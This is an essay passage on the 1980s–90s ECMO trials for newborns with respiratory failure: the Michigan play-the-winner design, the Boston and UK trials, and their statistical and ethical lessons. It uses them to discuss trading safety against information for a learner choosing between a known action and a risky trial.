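By the early 1980s, Robert Bartlett's group at the University of Michigan and its partners had treated 55 newborns who were close to death, and 56% had survived. Bartlett and his colleagues wanted a randomised trial but didn't want to withhold a treatment they believed in from half the infants, so they used an adaptive design called randomised play-the-winner. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes the design as drawing balls from an urn.

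The urn began with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. For each infant, the statisticians drew a ball to choose the treatment, then put it back. They added an ECMO ball if the infant survived on ECMO or died on conventional treatment, and a conventional ball otherwise. Random assignment would stop once they had added ten balls of one type.

The first infant received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died. The third infant then had 3 to 1 odds of receiving ECMO. That infant and every later one received it, including two treated after the urn had reached its limit. All 11 infants treated with ECMO recovered enough to count as survivors, though three died later, one from a brain haemorrhage during treatment that had left severe damage.

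Bartlett and colleagues concluded that the trial proved the benefit of ECMO. Critics replied that it had only one control patient, who was also the sickest infant in the trial, according to Ware (1989) in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*. The conclusion depended on the claim that conventional treatment would have failed in at least 80% of such infants. Pawel and Held (2025) reanalyzed the trial in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* and found that the probability that ECMO is better depends on starting beliefs. It is 0.99 for someone who rules out equal effectiveness in advance and 0.86 for someone who gives equal effectiveness a 50% chance.

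Ware and his colleagues in Boston ran a second trial with a fixed limit on deaths. They assigned infants to the two treatments equally often until four had died on one of them, then gave every later infant the other. In the randomised phase, four of ten infants died on conventional treatment and none of nine on ECMO. Of the next 20 infants, all given ECMO, 19 survived.

Neither trial convinced doctors in Britain, who also feared that infants saved by ECMO would be left severely disabled. The British centres agreed to offer it only within a large trial with equal allocation. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) reports that 55 hospitals enrolled 185 infants between 1993 and 1995. The organisers stopped recruitment early on the advice of an independent data-monitoring committee.

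| Trial | Deaths with conventional treatment | Deaths with ECMO |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Boston, randomised phase | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Boston, ECMO only | none treated | 1 of 20 |
| United Kingdom, 1993–95 | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

The UK figures count every infant assigned to ECMO, although 16% of them never received it. The trial also included infants with a hole in the diaphragm, most of whom died whichever treatment they were assigned to.

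The University of Leicester's *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in newborn babies* reports that after seven years, 37% of the ECMO group had died or were severely disabled, compared with 59% of the other group. It estimates that the national service set up after the trial had saved about 340 lives by 2013.

### What the first trial saved and cost

Equal allocation would have put about six of the 12 Michigan infants on conventional treatment instead of one. If 40% of infants on conventional treatment died, as in Boston, the adaptive design saved about two lives. If 80% died, as the Michigan team expected, it saved about four.

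The drawback was weak evidence. Macrae and Field, two doctors looking back on the UK trial in *Our study 20 years on* (2016), write that ECMO spread quickly in the United States but that the poor quality of the two early American trials held it back elsewhere. Ware and his colleagues wrote in 1985 that the Michigan data did not justify routine use, so they assigned ten more infants to conventional treatment, and four died. In the UK trial, 54 of the 92 infants assigned to conventional treatment died, compared with about 30 if they had died at the same rate as the ECMO group. Truog, who counts slightly fewer ECMO survivors, asks whether 22 babies were "unnecessarily sacrificed".

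The Michigan design was not to blame for all those deaths. A first trial with ten infants in each group would have had borderline results if conventional treatment was as good as it proved to be in Boston. Four deaths in ten against none in ten could arise by chance about 4% of the time if the treatments were equally good. No trial of that size could have shown how ECMO affected children's development, which was one of the main British worries. The British infants also could not get ECMO outside the trial, so joining it gave each of them an even chance of receiving it. Whether that excuses the trial depends on whether the centres were right to withhold ECMO from everyone else.

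*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* reports that researchers made little use of adaptive randomisation for the next 20 years, largely because of the controversy over ECMO. *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) blames the play-the-winner rule in particular, whose allocations vary widely from one run to another, and argues that less variable adaptive rules could have put more of the British infants on ECMO.

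A few forced trials at the start would have helped. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that they should have begun with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs and the same first two results, the third infant would have had a 3 in 8 chance of conventional treatment instead of 1 in 4.

Researchers now often assign the first patients equally, a practice called a burn-in, or keep every patient's chance of each treatment between 10% and 90%. In simulations by Pawel and Held, rules that moved patients quickly to the better-looking treatment generally produced more successes but less reliable conclusions. The restricted rules gave up some of those successes but usually still did better than equal allocation. In one setting with a burn-in of 50 and a large difference between treatments, successes could rise noticeably with almost no change in the reliability of one of the main estimates.

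### The case against caution

Conventional treatment looked like the safe choice, but it was doing harm too. Many doctors assumed that ECMO, which is highly invasive, would raise the rate of disability. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants* (Elbourne, Field and Mugford, 2002), a review of four randomised trials, found no such effect and suggests that prolonged aggressive ventilation did more damage. It estimates that treating three infants with ECMO prevents one death. A rule that compares a new action only with perfect safety overlooks the harm done by the existing treatment.

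But doctors know this only because of the trials. The same machine had failed in a randomised trial on adults in the 1970s, so enthusiasm for it was not good evidence that it worked. The harm of a familiar treatment is at least known, while a new one can be worse in ways nobody has thought of. This supports running a trial more than leaving things as they are.

Limits can also rest on poor estimates. The Boston team expected conventional treatment to fail in 80% of cases, because 11 of 13 similar infants at its hospitals had died. In the trial, 40% of the infants given conventional treatment died. Ware notes that the researchers had searched the old records for a subgroup with high mortality, which makes an overestimate likely.

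Donald Berry, a statistician who commented on Ware's paper, thought the historical evidence was already so strong that it was unethical to assign anyone to conventional treatment. Other statisticians complained that the Boston team had stopped conventional treatment too soon. The two sides disagreed mainly about how far to trust the old records, which no rule for weighing harm against information could settle.

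Maximizing expected value does not prevent such errors. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) derives an optimal ECMO trial that stops when the expected benefit of enrolling more patients no longer justifies the expected cost. If ECMO saves 80% of infants and conventional treatment saves 20%, the trial stops after a median of two infants per group and favors ECMO 83% of the time. But the design uses a prior that conventional treatment saves about 20% of infants, weighted roughly as if it came from 20 earlier cases, and in Boston conventional treatment saved 60%.

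A fixed limit can also be based on a wrong estimate, but the mistake can be less dangerous. The Boston team used the same mistaken estimate of 80% to choose its limit of four deaths, yet the limit capped the deaths in each group whatever the true rate was. When conventional treatment proved better than expected, the trial took longer to reach the limit and collected more evidence.

The hardest objection to answer is that the harm caused by caution goes unseen. The UK trial recorded 54 deaths in one group, but no record lists the infants who died elsewhere because their hospital had never tried ECMO. In a more recent example from adult medicine, a French-led trial compared early ECMO with routine care for severe lung failure. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports that the organisers stopped it for futility after 240 of 331 planned patients. By day 60, 35% of the ECMO group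 had died, against 46% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the difference was real, stopping early concealed a large benefit.

The benefits of a successful safety rule are also hard to see, because nobody can count the accidents it prevented. These hidden costs and benefits distort people's judgement in different directions. Regulators hear about the disasters they allowed, while the people who build a new treatment hear about the patients it might have saved. Two partial remedies are to estimate a trial's value before forgoing it, as in the calculations above, and to compare places with different rules.

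### Lowering the price

Safety conflicts less with a good final policy when the learner can get information without taking the full risk, for example by using a simulator. Suppose a simulator detects 90% of the cases in which the trial would end all later reward, and raises no false alarms. In the running example with γ = 0.99, the learner could then accept a trial whose risk before simulation is up to 12%, instead of 1.1%.

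A simulator that is too pessimistic can be worse than none. If it also rejects half of the good actions, the highest acceptable risk falls back to 1.1%, and even with no risk, the expected gain from using the simulator and then deciding is only 0.05 instead of 0.55.

Staged trials begin with the patients who have the least to lose. Bartlett's group first treated infants who were likely to die anyway, and moved on to a controlled trial only after many had survived. Staging also limits the harm. A patient's death is irreversible for the patient and the family, but doctors can keep learning, so the loss does not grow with each later patient as it does with each later round in the running example. The University of Leicester assumes about 100 suitable cases a year in the UK. At the trial's death rates, one year without ECMO would cause about as many extra deaths as the 24 or so in the conventional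 group.

That comparison can justify a trial to a health service, but it gives the parents of the 24 no reason to accept the trial. It also makes consent more important. In Michigan and Boston, the researchers asked for consent only from the parents of infants assigned to ECMO, reasoning that the other infants were getting their usual care. Truog reports that federal officials later reprimanded the Boston hospital. He doubts that parents would have valued hearing about a treatment their infants couldn't have, but concludes that the practice is probably unacceptable because it damages trust in research.

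A learner can also ask a mentor, which takes the mentor's time. But a mentor can only pass on what someone already knows, and in 1985 no one knew how much better ECMO was. Even without that knowledge, it is useful to have a committee that watches the results and can stop the trial, as in the UK. The committee also takes the decision to continue away from the bedside doctors, whose duty is to the infant they are treating.

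### When to accept the loss

Accepting a worse final policy is easiest to justify when the known action is already good and a failed trial would end all future rewards. The possible gain is then small compared with the possible loss, however heavily future rewards are weighted. The case is stronger still if the risk estimate rests on little evidence, if the people at risk would not benefit and have not agreed to the trial, or if someone else will soon supply the information without a trial, as when engineers are due to inspect a bridge next month.

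A worse final policy is hard to justify when the harm from a trial is recoverable and many later choices depend on what it would show, because a budget for experiments can then cover the trial. It is also hard to justify when the familiar option is killing people and only a trial can show whether the alternative is better. Even then, a trial can be too small. If its results have to convince sceptics, sparing a few patients the worse treatment can mean that many more receive it in the next trial.
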